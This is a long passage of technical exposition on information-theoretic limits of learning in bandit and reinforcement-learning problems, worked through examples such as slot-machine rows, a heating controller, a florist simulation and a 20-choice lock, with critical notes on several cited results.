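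Thompson sampling also has a second lower bound on the information it gains, because the inequality in an earlier section shows that a large loss implies a large information gain. The two lower bounds are equal at a loss of about 320 coins. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior must therefore gain at least 1.8 of the 4 bits in 10,000 rounds, whatever its loss.

A learner needs far less information when many actions are good. Suppose eight of the 16 machines pay 0.6 and the rest pay 0.5. Identifying all eight good machines takes 13.7 bits, since there are 12,870 possible sets. But a hint that names one of the good machines at random gives only 1 bit of information about the set, and it lets the learner pull a good machine every time.

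Shufaro and colleagues extend the reduction to other kinds of decision. They choose K candidate decisions, any two of which differ in reward by at least ε. A decision less than ε/2 from one candidate is more than ε/2 from all the others, so a learner that consistently plays close to the best candidate has in effect identified it. Their bound is

Regret ≥ (Tε/2) × [1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K].

### How much loss no learner can avoid

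Fano's inequality turns an upper limit on information into a lower limit on regret. In the noisy row, each pull reveals at most 0.0073 bits, so a learner has at most 1.7 bits after 230 pulls. At least 35% of those pulls must then have been wrong, so the learner loses at least about 8 coins. Regret never falls as play continues, so every learner that starts without a tip loses at least that much in any longer run.

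The 8 coins apply to a gap of a tenth of a coin. With a smaller gap, each mistake loses less but is harder to detect, and the gap that causes the largest total loss depends on the length of the run. With K machines and T pulls, a learner can pull each machine only T/K times on average. If one machine is better by ½√(K/T), which is 0.02 for 16 machines and 10,000 pulls, that many pulls provide only about half a nat of evidence for it, too little to find it reliably. The learner therefore uses a sizeable share of its pulls on worse machines and loses an amount proportional to √(KT).

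The entropy bound for Thompson sampling is higher than this lower bound by a factor of about √(log K) when the prior is uniform. Devraj and colleagues show that, for rows with one slightly better machine, the extra factor comes from the proof, which uses the worst-case information ratio for every round. Under Thompson sampling, the ratio eventually falls to 8 or less with high probability, however many machines there are. They use this to prove that Thompson sampling loses at most 6√(2KT) on such rows.

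### Trading bits for reward

Shufaro and colleagues ask how much information can make up for a given amount of regret. They compare a learner that has already played for a while, losing reward in the process, with a newcomer that can get advice from an outside source, such as a person or a language model. They ask how many bits of information the newcomer needs from that source to catch up.

Their main result concerns a learner that gathers at most R bits about which of K actions is best, where R is at most log₂ K. Its worst-case regret is at least proportional to

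√(KT × log K / R).

The proof starts from the argument for √(KT) and assumes that a limit of R bits reduces what the learner can find out to a fraction R/log K of what it was. The hardest gap and the regret then both grow by a factor of √(log K / R). If R is zero, the learner can only guess, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

For 1,024 actions and a million rounds, the formula gives a lower bound of 32,000 when R is the full 10 bits, 45,000 when R is 5 bits and 101,000 when R is 1 bit. These numbers omit a constant factor, so mainly their ratios are meaningful. Cutting the information to a quarter doubles the lower bound. Shufaro and colleagues also state an upper bound for Thompson sampling, proportional to log K × √(KT/R). It exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log K), or about 3.2 for 1,024 actions.

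In the statement of the upper bound, R is the total information over the whole run, but in the proof it is the information gained in each round. If R is the total, Fano's inequality contradicts the bound. A learner that has only 5 of the 10 bits it needs pulls the wrong arm at least 40% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, it loses at least 0.04 coins per round, so its total loss exceeds the stated upper bound after about 6 million rounds. A learner whose total information stays well below log K therefore has regret that grows in proportion to T, not √T.

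The lower bound is also for the worst case, meaning the prior and the gap that are hardest for a given T and R, and the hardest gap shrinks as T grows. In the earlier example where the best machine pays 0.501 and the others 0.5, even a learner with zero bits loses less than 10 coins in 10,000 rounds. The bound doesn't apply to that row, and it doesn't imply that a learner with few bits performs badly on a typical problem. Shufaro and colleagues also note that their analysis assumes outside advice is available whatever the learner has done, which may fail when earlier actions affect the quality or cost of the advice.

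### A test with language models

Shufaro and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. For each question, a program receives a small language model's answer and decides whether to call a larger model. A correct answer adds 1 point to the score, and each call to the larger model subtracts 0.1.

The small model assigns probabilities to the answers A to D. The program measures how far these are from 25% each, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence in bits, and compares the divergence with a threshold. According to the paper, the program calls the large model when the divergence is above the threshold. That would send the large model the questions the small model is most sure about, so the program presumably did the reverse. The comparison policy calls the large model equally often but at random. The table gives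 the average regret over 200 questions, across ten random sets of questions, with Mixtral 8x7B as the large model.

| Small model | Half the questions to the large model: bits / random | 70% to the large model: bits / random |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36 / 38.7 | 26.6 / 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 38 / 44.5 | 32 / 35.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 35.0 / 44.0 | 27.0 / 34.0 |

Choosing by bits lowered regret in all six comparisons, by 7% to 21%. Calling the large model for every question lowered it further, to 18.2 when Mistral 7B was the small model, so the method helps only when calls to the large model are limited. With Mistral 7B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the large one, choosing by bits made little difference at a 50% share (40 against 40.4), probably because the two models are similar in size.

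Shufaro and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the share of questions sent to the large model. This holds for Mistral 7B, but for Gemma 2B the benefit shrinks from 6.5 to 3.6 to 1 as the share rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. The experiment supports asking for help when uncertain. It doesn't test the formula with R, because the bits here describe one question at a time and don't accumulate into knowledge about a best action.

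### Why a learner must keep checking inferior actions

The limits so far concern a run of a given length in the hardest environment. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins asked what a good learner must do in one fixed environment as the run gets longer. They considered learners that do reasonably well everywhere, meaning that their regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every possible environment. Such a learner must try each inferior action a at least about

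ln T / D(P_a ‖ P*)

times, where P_a is the reward distribution of that action, P* is that of the best action, and D is measured in nats.

The argument compares two worlds. In the real one, machine a pays 0.5 and the best machine pays 0.6. In the other, machine a pays slightly more than 0.6 and everything else is the same. If the learner pulls machine a only n times, the other world would produce rewards like those the learner saw with probability roughly e^(−nD). The learner would then neglect machine a for nearly the whole run, even though it is the best machine in that world. To keep its regret low there too, the learner must make this probability about 1/T or smaller, so n must be at least ln T / D.

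Here D is 0.0204 nats, so the learner must pull each inferior machine about 49 × ln T times, or 451 times in a run of 10,000 rounds and 677 times in a run of a million. With fifteen inferior machines, the loss is about 677 coins in the shorter run and 1,015 in the longer one, an increase of only half for a run a hundred times as long.

The 677 coins are more than the 471 that Thompson sampling can lose at most on the same row. The two figures don't conflict, because the gambler in the Thompson sampling example knows that one machine pays 0.6 and the others 0.5. Once confident that a machine pays 0.6, this gambler can stop checking the rest. A learner that doesn't know the possible payouts can never rule out that a neglected machine pays 0.61. The Lai-Robbins bound also applies only in the limit of very long runs, and a learner can lose less in a short run.

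Russo and Van Roy point out that the Lai-Robbins bound resembles the information ratio, since both compare a difference in average rewards with a Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also report that several groups have proved Thompson sampling reaches the Lai-Robbins bound on unrelated machines if it starts from a fixed, uninformative prior.

For a small gap, D is about 2 × gap² when the pass rates are near 50%, so each inferior machine adds about ln T / (2 × gap) to the loss. Small gaps therefore lead to large losses in the long run, but in a short run the loss is small because it can't exceed gap × T. The two effects balance when the gap is close to √(K/T), apart from a logarithm, which is why the worst-case loss grows like √(KT) even though the loss in any fixed environment eventually grows like ln T.

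### The decision-estimation coefficient

Both approaches need a separate argument for each kind of problem. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin defined a single number to measure how hard any problem of this type is. They called it the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC).

Suppose the learner has a current estimate of the environment, M̄, and a set of environments that might be the true one. For a price γ > 0, the DEC is

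min over mixes of actions p, max over environments M: [expected regret of p in M − γ × expected distance between M and M̄ under p].

The distance is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the distribution of what the learner sees differs between the two environments. It is about half the Kullback-Leibler divergence when the two distributions are close. A low DEC means that the learner has a mix of actions whose results clearly contradict the estimate in any environment where the mix loses a lot.

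Suppose the learner estimates that all 16 machines pay 0.5. The best mix is then uniform by symmetry. If one machine really pays 0.6, the learner loses 0.094 coins per round with this mix. The learner pulls that machine one time in 16, and the distance between payout rates of 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.0101, so the expected distance is 0.00063. The DEC for this estimate is 0.094 − 0.00063 × γ, which reaches zero when γ is about 148.

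This leads to an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round, a statistical method estimates the environment from the data so far, and the learner plays the mix that attains the minimum above. Its regret over T rounds is at most about

T × DEC + γ × (total estimation error),

with the DEC taken at the worst estimate. If there are finitely many possible environments, the total estimation error is at most about the logarithm of their number.

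The information ratio divides squared regret by information gain, whereas the DEC subtracts a multiple of an information measure from regret. If the ratio is at most Γ, each round's regret − γ × (information gain) is at most Γ/(4γ), as with the weighted sum in the previous section. Summing over T rounds, regret is at most TΓ/(4γ) + γ × H(A*), and the best choice of γ gives √(Γ × H(A*) × T), the same bound as before. The information ratio averages over the learner's posterior and measures information about A*, while the DEC needs no prior, takes the worst environment, and measures how far the estimate of the whole environment is from the truth.

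The DEC also gives a lower bound on regret for every algorithm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that ordinary statistical learning has, roughly, one algorithm to consider, but when a learner's choices determine its data, one can't work out how hard a problem is without also working out how to explore. The DEC does both, since it gives the lower bound and determines how much the algorithm should explore.

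The upper and lower bounds still don't meet. One reason, given by Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023), is that the earlier lower bound on expected regret covered only environments close to the estimate, which may be an easier set than the full one. They improved on that result, but the upper bound still includes an estimation error that the lower bound lacks. In the earlier example where the fifteen inferior machines pay 0.5 or 0.4, there are 2¹⁹ possible environments, so the estimation error is based on the 19 bits needed to identify the environment, although finding the best machine takes only 4.

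### Charging only for what the learner needs

*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) addresses that excess by letting the analyst choose what counts as knowledge. This choice, called the index, can be the best action, the best policy or the entire environment. Xu also replaces the full history with a shorter summary, which must still determine the available actions, what the learner will see next, the losses and the summary's own next value. The title refers to Bellman's method of planning backwards from the last round.

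The upper bound depends on how much information the learner needs to identify the index, and its analysis accounts for how each choice affects later rounds. The lower bound is a version of Fano's inequality for learners that choose their own data. It compares the real run with a "ghost" run, in which the history is independent of the true index, and uses the probability that a ghost run would look successful by chance.

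In the row of 16 machines, call a run successful if it loses less than 0.05 coins per round, which requires more than half the pulls to go to the best machine. A learner can give more than half its pulls to only one machine, so a ghost run succeeds with probability at most 1/16. Xu's condition is

information about the index + ln 2 ≤ ½ ln(1/probability of ghost success).

Here any learner that gains at most 1 bit meets the condition, so by the theorem it loses on average at least half the threshold, or about 250 coins over 10,000 rounds. Plain Fano gives a stronger bound of 512 coins for this symmetric case. But the ghost comparison doesn't need a list of equally likely candidates separated by a fixed gap, and it can follow how the learner's beliefs change during the run. For linear problems whose actions are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, Xu obtains a lower bound proportional to d√T,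 which matches the best upper bounds up to logarithms. The method of Shufaro and colleagues gives only √(dT) for linear rewards.

Xu then gives conditions under which the upper and lower bounds agree. The upper bound must give a similar regret when evaluated with only as much information as the lower bound requires, and it must not grow too fast as the information increases. If both conditions hold and there are 1,024 equally likely indices, the information in the upper bound is at most five times that in the lower bound, and the two amounts can be equal when few indices suit any one history. But Xu notes that none of the paper's examples verifies both conditions. Where the paper's upper and lower bounds match, at least one comes from a separate argument. The conditions offer a way to close the gap between the bounds, but nobody has yet fully applied them to a specific problem.

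The paper's main application shows how a learner can do worse by trying to learn too much. GP-UCB is an upper-confidence-bound algorithm for large sets of related actions. It gives each action a bonus proportional to the uncertainty about its reward, and the bonus also grows with the most information any series of trials could provide. Xu's example has one action with no reward, one "hub" action, and a large "cloud" of actions that each give very little reward at best. A learner that ignores the cloud loses only a little reward per round. However, the cloud contains so many actions that it inflates the bonuses, and GP-UCB keeps trying new cloud actions.

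In a simulation with 16,384 rounds, the hub gave an average reward of 0.25 per round and every other action gave none. Three versions of GP-UCB had average regret between 4,073 and 4,084, out of a possible 4,096. A rule that considered only the hub and the zero action had average regret of 15.6. This rule had an advantage because it used the fact that the hub's average reward was either 0.25 or −0.25, so it had to determine only the sign. Xu also proves, for a related example with a fixed set of actions, that the regret of two versions of GP-UCB grows in proportion to T while the best achievable regret grows more slowly.

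### Lower bounds for a given prior

Russo and Van Roy described general lower bounds that depend on the prior as an important direction for research. Shufaro and colleagues mention later results for specific kinds of prior, such as normal distributions. Their own bound, proportional to √(K × H(A*) × T / log K), can hold only for the hardest problems with a given entropy.

The formula fails, for example, on the noise-free machines, where one of the 16 always pays and the others never do. A learner that tries them in order makes 7.5 wrong pulls on average before finding the right one and loses nothing after that, but the formula grows without limit as T increases. The learner also meets Shufaro and colleagues' condition that its choice in each round differ enough from the prior. H(A*) is 4 bits here, as in the noisy row, so no formula based only on K, T and the entropy of A* can give the right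 regret for every prior.

Xu's theorem comes closer to what Russo and Van Roy asked for. For any prior, one can calculate the most information any learner could gain in T rounds and the highest probability of ghost success. If these satisfy the condition above, every learner has a Bayesian regret of at least half the threshold times T under that prior. The theorem requires that total losses never be negative, and both quantities may be hard to compute. The bound can also be weak. For the noisy row, the ceiling of 0.0073 bits per pull ensures that the condition holds for 137 pulls, which guarantees only that the loss is at least 3.4 coins.

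## What changes when the learner must find a policy for many-step episodes?

In an episode with many steps, each action changes the situation the learner faces next, so a reward at the end may depend on a choice made many steps earlier. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has S states, A actions in each state and L steps per episode. The reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action and, in some versions, the step.

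A heating controller, for example, might distinguish 100 conditions of a building and have four settings. Each day is an episode of 20 decisions, and each decision earns a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how comfortable the building is. At first, the controller has no information about how its settings change the building's condition.

### The bits in an optimal policy

A policy that picks one action in each state is a table with S entries, and there are A^S such tables. The entropy of the optimal policy is therefore at most S × log₂ A, which is 200 bits for the controller. If the best setting also depends on the time left in the day, the table needs an entry for every state at every step, and the limit rises to L × S × log₂ A, or 4,000 bits.

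A learner may need far fewer bits than this. The episode with four left-or-right choices from the first section has 15 situations that call for a choice, so a table listing the choice in each one takes 15 bits. If nothing can push the learner off the best route, the 11 entries off that route don't matter, and the learner needs only the 4 bits that pick out one of the 16 routes.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, give conditions under which every entry matters. They prove that someone who knows nothing about an environment would learn exactly S × log₂ A bits about it from seeing its optimal policy.

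The proof compares any two policies. In an environment where the first is optimal, swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where they differ creates a new environment. There, the second policy does exactly what the first did before, so it is optimal. The swap matches environments one to one, so under a uniform prior each of the A^S policies is equally likely to be optimal. Exact ties have probability zero, so knowing the optimal policy narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/A^S of them.

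Because the environment determines the optimal policy, a learner's history must also contain at least this much information before the learner can be certain of the policy. For the controller, that is 200 bits. A complete description of the controller's environment would need 39,600 transition probabilities (99 for each of the 400 pairs of condition and setting), which would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly.

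The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the learner maximises a total, a discounted total or a long-run average. Any smooth prior that doesn't change when the actions are relabelled gives the same figure. If a designer knows that setting 4 heats more than setting 1, the prior lacks this symmetry, and the controller may need fewer than 200 bits. Harwood and colleagues also assume that the learner sees the state and that the policy is exactly optimal, with no memory or randomness. They leave the information in near-optimal policies for future work.

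### Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

Thompson sampling carries over to episodes almost unchanged. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one complete environment from its posterior, works out the best policy for that environment, and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior with everything it saw. In 2000, Malcolm Strens proposed drawing whole environments this way. Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a regret bound for the method, usually abbreviated PSRL, in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013).

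To find the best policy, the learner works backwards from the last decision and averages over all possible next states for each state and action. This takes the controller about 800,000 multiplications a day. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists having to solve only one sampled environment per episode as an advantage of PSRL.

Given the history, the environment that PSRL draws and the true environment have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both on average. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals what the policy would earn in the drawn environment minus what it earns in the true one. This difference is a sum of per-step errors about the rewards and next states of the state-action pairs that the policy visits. So when the expected regret is large, PSRL must be uncertain about rewards or transitions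 that it is about to observe, and it learns from observing them.

### Why counting policies as actions fails

PSRL is Thompson sampling with whole policies as actions, so Russo and Van Roy's regret bound applies directly once the day's reward is rescaled between 0 and 1. But their general limit on the information ratio is half the number of actions, and the controller has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. The bound therefore guarantees an average loss below 5% only after about 4 × 10⁶⁴ days.

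That limit allows for unrelated actions, but two heating policies that differ in only one of the 100 conditions lead to nearly identical days, so a day under one gives almost as much information about the other. The controller also sees the sequence of conditions and rewards, whereas the general argument uses only the total reward.

Lu and Van Roy (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by changing the learning target. They consider it hard to quantify what an episode reveals about the optimal policy, so they measure what it reveals about the environment, θ. The chain rule splits this information into one term per step, and the regret splits into one error per step, which lets them bound each error by the information at a similar step. For T episodes their bound is, apart from constants and logarithms,

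L^1.5 × √(T × I(θ; D_T)).

The bound no longer depends on the number of policies. For environments whose rules are the same at every step, they prove that I(θ; D_T) is at most about S²A, because there are roughly that many transition probabilities and the information about each grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. They conjecture that SA is enough under suitable conditions, and their simulations support this. The proven bound gives a rate of √(S²AL³T), which is no better than the one Osband and colleagues proved in 2013 without restricting the prior, but the newer bound shrinks when the learner starts out well informed.

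Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, define the information ratio for a whole episode as the squared expected regret divided by the information the episode gives about the environment. They prove that this ratio is at most 2SAL³ on average for both PSRL and IDS. For the controller, with the day's reward rescaled as before, the bound is 16,000 instead of about 10⁶⁰. The learner gains at most 2S²AL × ln(SLT) nats in total, so its regret grows no faster than √(S³A²L⁴T), ignoring constants and logarithms. They allow the rules to differ between steps and don't require a particular family of priors, but they assume that the learner knows the rewards and that its beliefs about different steps are independent.

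The controller doesn't need to learn the whole environment. Hao and Lattimore therefore sort environments into groups in which the best policy for one earns within ε of the optimal reward in any other. Identifying the group takes at most SAL × ln(4L²/ε) nats, which removes a factor of S. Their proof had a gap because it used a lemma that doesn't apply to the simplified environments they built from these groups.

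*Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2023) repaired the construction and then tightened the bound on the ratio. Once the learner has nearly identified the true environment, the expected ratio is at most 2λ²L, which doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. λ measures how much the best achievable future reward differs between states, and is at most L + 1. It can be much smaller if a learner can get from any state to any other in a few steps, because a learner in a bad state then loses only the reward it misses while leaving.

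This result has two drawbacks. It adds a constant to the regret for the period before the learner has nearly identified the environment, and Moradipari and colleagues warn that this constant can dominate in practice. It also requires optimal policies to try almost every action in almost every state with some probability. Ordinary optimal policies choose one action per state, so meeting this condition usually requires policies that sometimes act at random.

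### The best possible rate

Goo and Hong (September 2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that unmodified PSRL has regret of about √(SAL³T) under any prior. No algorithm can achieve a better rate for the hardest priors.

Goo and Hong use confidence intervals instead of the information ratio. A proof that bounds the ratio and the entropy separately may take the worst value of each from different priors, although no single prior makes both large. They construct an example in which this makes the bound much too high. Their own proof also uses the fact that uncertainties at different steps partly cancel. An episode's total reward is at most L, so the variances at its L steps add up to about L², whereas a proof that treats each step separately has to allow for L³.

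For the heating controller, the rates imply that the average loss falls to 1 out of a possible 20 after the following numbers of days. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

| Result | Regret grows like | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Lattimore, learning the whole environment | √(S³A²L⁴T) | 2.6 trillion |
| Lu and Van Roy, if the rules are the same at every step | √(S²AL³T) | 320 million |
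| Moradipari and colleagues, with λ = L | √(SAL⁴T) | 64 million |
| Goo and Hong | √(SAL³T) | 3.2 million |

The last figure, 3.2 million days, is too low for a run of that length because Goo and Hong's bound has a second term, proportional to S²AL², which grows with T only through logarithms. Including it raises the figure to about 25 million days. They expect a sharper proof to reduce this term.

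Even 3.2 million days is almost 9,000 years. The number is this large because the guarantee covers every prior, including ones under which each of the 400 pairs of condition and setting needs separate testing. If ten unknown weights per step determine all the transition probabilities and the controller knows the rewards, Goo and Hong's rate becomes d√(L³T), with d = 10, and the same calculation gives 800,000 days however many conditions there are.

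### A florist who needs seven bits

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares a regret bound with measured losses in a simulated online florist's shop. Each season has 20 periods and starts with 15 bouquets. In every period the florist chooses a bid for a search advertisement and a discount on a bouquet sold with a vase, from 22,801 possible combinations. The best choice depends on how many periods and bouquets are left, which gives 300 states. A table with one combination for each state could contain about 4,300 bits.

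The florist has far less to learn, because the prior leaves only three numbers about the market unknown. They describe how clicks respond to the bid and how strong and varied demand is. Each has five possible values, so there are 125 possible markets and the entropy of the best plan is less than 7 bits.

Mohammadi applies Russo and Van Roy's bound with seasons as rounds and season plans as actions. Over 500 seasons it allows a loss of

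1,700 × √(½ × 125 × ln 125 × 500) ≈ $660,000,

where $1,700 is the largest possible range of a season's revenue. A florist who knew the market from the start would earn about $804 a season at the baseline setting, or $402,000 in total, so the bound is higher than everything there is to earn. In the simulation, PSRL lost $37 at the baseline and $109 on average over the prior. The bound is also an average over the prior, so the fair comparison is with $109, which is about 6,000 times lower.

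Part of the gap comes from treating the plans as unrelated. Ten of the 25 combinations of demand strength and variety lead to the same plan for a given click response, so there are at most 80 distinct plans. Counting only those lowers the bound to about $475,000. Even if each season revealed what every plan would have earned, the information ratio would be ½ and the bound would still be about $59,000. Most of what remains comes from the √T growth, which allows for markets so similar that the florist keeps making costly mistakes for hundreds of seasons. In the simulation, each season's clicks and purchases quickly distinguished the markets, and PSRL lost $33 of its $37 in the first ten seasons.

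PSRL's low loss also depends on what the florist knew beforehand. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action directly from the revenue it earns, had no model of demand and lost $49,456 at the baseline. The simulated market always matched one of the 125 candidates, and the calibration used no retailer's records, so a real florist with a wrong model could do much worse than PSRL did here.

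Mohammadi's preferred method draws a new market every period instead of once a season. It lost only $34 on average over the prior, less than a third of PSRL's loss, but Mohammadi knows of no comparable regret bound for it. The difference is greatest when the florist starts out almost certain that advertising doesn't work. If the prior gives a 2% chance that clicks respond to bids, PSRL first bids after 50 seasons on average, because it draws only once a season, while drawing every period reduces the wait to about three. A florist who plans with average beliefs never bids, so never sees evidence that bidding pays.

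### A lock with 20 choices

Some problems do reach the worst case. Suppose an episode consists of 20 left-or-right choices, and the learner gets a reward of 1 at the end only if all 20 match a secret sequence. This is the earlier problem of the 20 switches and the lamp, turned into an episode. Identifying the optimal sequence again takes 20 bits of information, and each failure rules out only one of about a million sequences.

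The expected information from the first episode is 0.00002 bits, and nearly all of that comes from the chance of success. After 524,288 different sequences have failed, half remain and the learner has gained 1 of the 20 bits.

A learner that never repeats a sequence takes about 524,000 episodes on average to open the lock, half the worst case. One that guesses without remembering its failures takes about a million on average. PSRL's information ratio in the first episode is about 71,000, within a factor of eight of the general limit of K/2. Treating every policy as a separate action is reasonable here, because a failed sequence gives almost no information about the others.

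The lock is consistent with the rates for Markov decision processes, which grow only polynomially with the number of states, because it has 1,048,575 states in which the learner has to choose. The reward depends on the whole sequence, so a state must record every choice made so far.

Suppose the lock also has a light that stays green until the first mistake, then turns red. The reward is unchanged, but two states per step are now enough to describe the lock. Each step has only two options, so an episode reveals the correct choice at every step up to and including the first mistake. The learner repeats the choices it knows and guesses the rest, so it fails at most 20 times and 10 times on average. It learns the same 20 bits about 50,000 times faster, and almost all of the information comes from the light.

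A second reward can also help. If the lock gives one reward for getting the first ten choices right and another for getting all 20 right, the learner can search each half separately. It then knows the sequence after at most 1,023 + 1,023 = 2,046 failures.

### Measuring how much the return reveals

In 2021, researchers tried to measure this kind of difficulty directly on the benchmarks of the time. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, measured the mutual information between a policy's parameters and its return, which is the total reward of an episode. If R is the return and Θ the parameters, which come from some chosen distribution, the definition in *Policy Information Capacity* is

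I(R; Θ) = H(R) − average of H(R | Θ = θ).

The first term is large when different policies earn different returns, and the second is small when each policy earns nearly the same return every time. The capacity is 1 bit if half the policies always score 1 and the other half always score 0, and it is zero if every policy's return is a coin toss. A second measure replaces the return with a variable that indicates whether the episode was optimal.

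Furuta and colleagues tested both measures on toy problems and on simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both measures correlated more strongly than various alternatives with how well learning algorithms solved the tasks. The team also used the measures to choose reward designs and policy architectures without running full training experiments.

When every sequence is equally likely, the 20-choice lock has a capacity of 0.00002 bits, which correctly indicates that it is very hard to solve. Adding a light to the lock doesn't change the capacity, because the light doesn't change any policy's return. But a learner that watches the light needs only about ten failures to find the right sequence, so the measure can greatly overstate the difficulty of a task whose states reveal more than its rewards.

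## What can a learner with a near-optimal policy still not know about the objective?

A shop can show a customer any selection from ten products. The customer takes their favourite of those on display and leaves a review, which is the shop's reward. The review is 1 for the customer's favourite of all ten, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on down to 1/10. The shop doesn't know the ranking, and all 3,628,800 possible rankings are equally likely, so H(θ) is 21.8 bits.

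The shop's best policy is to show everything and let the customer choose, which earns 1 every time whatever the ranking is. H(A*) is therefore zero, and the shop needs none of the 21.8 bits to choose the best action.

Russo and Van Roy use this example to compare two learners. The first uses ordinary IDS, which counts only information about A*. There is none to gain, so the learner shows all ten products in every round and has no regret. The first round reveals the favourite, which gives 3.3 bits of information, and later rounds add nothing new. The learner never learns the other 18.5 bits.

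The second learner also values information about θ. In each round it maximises

expected reward + λ × information about θ,

where λ is the price it puts on a bit. In the first round it shows everything and learns the favourite. In the second it leaves the favourite out, earns 1/2 instead of 1, and learns the customer's second choice, which is worth 3.2 bits. In round k it gives up 1 − 1/k of reward for log₂(11 − k) bits, and it goes back to the full display once the bits are no longer worth the loss. If λ is 0.3, that happens in round 5, after the learner has given up 1.9 in reward and learned 12.3 bits. To learn the whole ranking this way it would have to value a bit at more than 0.89, and it would give up 6.2 in total.

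This description simplifies what the formula recommends. For example, showing eight of the nine remaining products in the second round would reveal 3.5 bits instead of 3.2 and lower the expected reward by only 0.02. A learner that followed the formula exactly would explore the ranking differently, but it would still give up reward to learn facts that can't improve its display.

Those facts could matter if the favourite later sold out and the shop had room for only one product. The first learner would have to guess among nine, for an average reward of 0.21, while a learner that knew the second choice would earn 0.5.

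### Deciding what to learn

The two learners have different learning targets, meaning the quantities they set out to learn. Lu and colleagues call the target χ and give a designer two criteria for choosing it. Learning χ should take a modest number of bits, and a learner that knows χ should be able to follow a policy with modest regret. The optimal action meets the second criterion perfectly but may take too many bits to learn. Learning the whole environment θ may take even more, because its entropy H(θ) is often infinite.

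Their regret bound has one term for each criterion:

Regret(T) ≤ √(Γ × I(χ; θ) × T) + regret of the target policy over T rounds.

The proof splits the learner's regret into two parts. The first is the reward the learner loses compared with the target policy, which the information-ratio argument bounds as before, using information about χ instead of A*. The second is the reward the target policy loses compared with the optimal policy. If χ is A*, the second part is zero and the formula reduces to Russo and Van Roy's bound.

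Lu and colleagues also separate what a learner seeks from what it retains. A learner with limited memory can't store everything its history reveals about θ, so its designer has to choose a simplified description of the environment for it to update. The learning target is then a function of that description. In an environment where many situations lead to large losses, the learner may remember that they are bad, but it has no reason to revisit them to learn how they work.

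### Good enough

With a million unrelated machines, finding the best one takes 20 bits of information and very many pulls. If each machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, about one machine in 20 pays within 0.05 of the best, so the learner could aim for the first such machine in the row. Lu and colleagues report that the entropy of this target is at most 1.44 + log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that a machine is good enough. Here that limit is 5.8 bits, and adding more machines wouldn't raise it.

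Over a million rounds, the earlier regret bounds for unrelated machines exceed a million coins, which is more than any learner could lose. The bound for the good-enough target is about 99,000 coins, including 50,000 for settling for a machine that pays 0.05 coins less per round than the best.

Economists and psychologists call this kind of choice satisficing. Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, built it into Thompson sampling with one extra step. After drawing an environment and finding its best action, the learner checks whether any action it has already tried is within a tolerance ε of the best in that environment. If so, it repeats the earliest such action.

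The difference is clear in a problem with infinitely many actions, whose rewards have no noise and lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ordinary Thompson sampling never plays the same action twice, because some untried action is always better than the best one so far. It therefore loses half a coin per round on average, for a total discounted loss of 50 coins if each round counts 1% less than the one before. The satisficing version with ε = 0.1 settles on the first action whose reward exceeds 0.9, which takes ten tries on average, and its total discounted loss is at most 10 coins. In simulations of four problems with 250 actions each, its losses also fell sooner than those of ordinary Thompson sampling, although the problems were designed to make good actions much easier to find than the best one.

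A satisficing learner knows even less about θ than one that finds the best action. In the example without noise, it stops after learning the exact rewards of about ten actions and nothing about the others. Satisficing doesn't help if only one action gives any reward, as in the lock with 20 choices, because every action is then either perfect or useless.

### A blurred copy of the environment

Instead of aiming for a good-enough action, a learner can aim for a good-enough description of θ. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, sort the possible environments into the same kind of groups that Hao and Lattimore later used for many-step episodes, so that the best action for one loses at most ε in any other in its group. The learning target ψ is the group that contains the true environment, and the regret of Thompson sampling is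 at most

√(Γ × I(θ; ψ) × T) + εT.

Suppose a learner sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 minus the distance from an unknown best setting. Stating the best setting exactly takes infinitely many bits. If the learner accepts a loss of 0.05, it can divide the dial into 20 sections, and identifying the section that contains the best setting takes 4.3 bits. Each halving of the accepted loss adds one bit.

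For linear rewards with d features, Dong and Van Roy prove that (1/ε + 1)^d groups are enough. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.05, this is at most 44 bits, however many actions there are. The learner doesn't need to know about the groups, since they appear only in the proof and the learner runs ordinary Thompson sampling throughout. The proof therefore works for every tolerance at once, and choosing the best one gives a regret bound of

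d × √(T × ln(3 + 3√(2T)/d)).

For ten features and a million rounds, the new bound is about 24,600. The older bound, which uses H(A*), is lower unless H(A*) exceeds 175 bits, so the new one is useful mainly when the set of actions is enormous or continuous.

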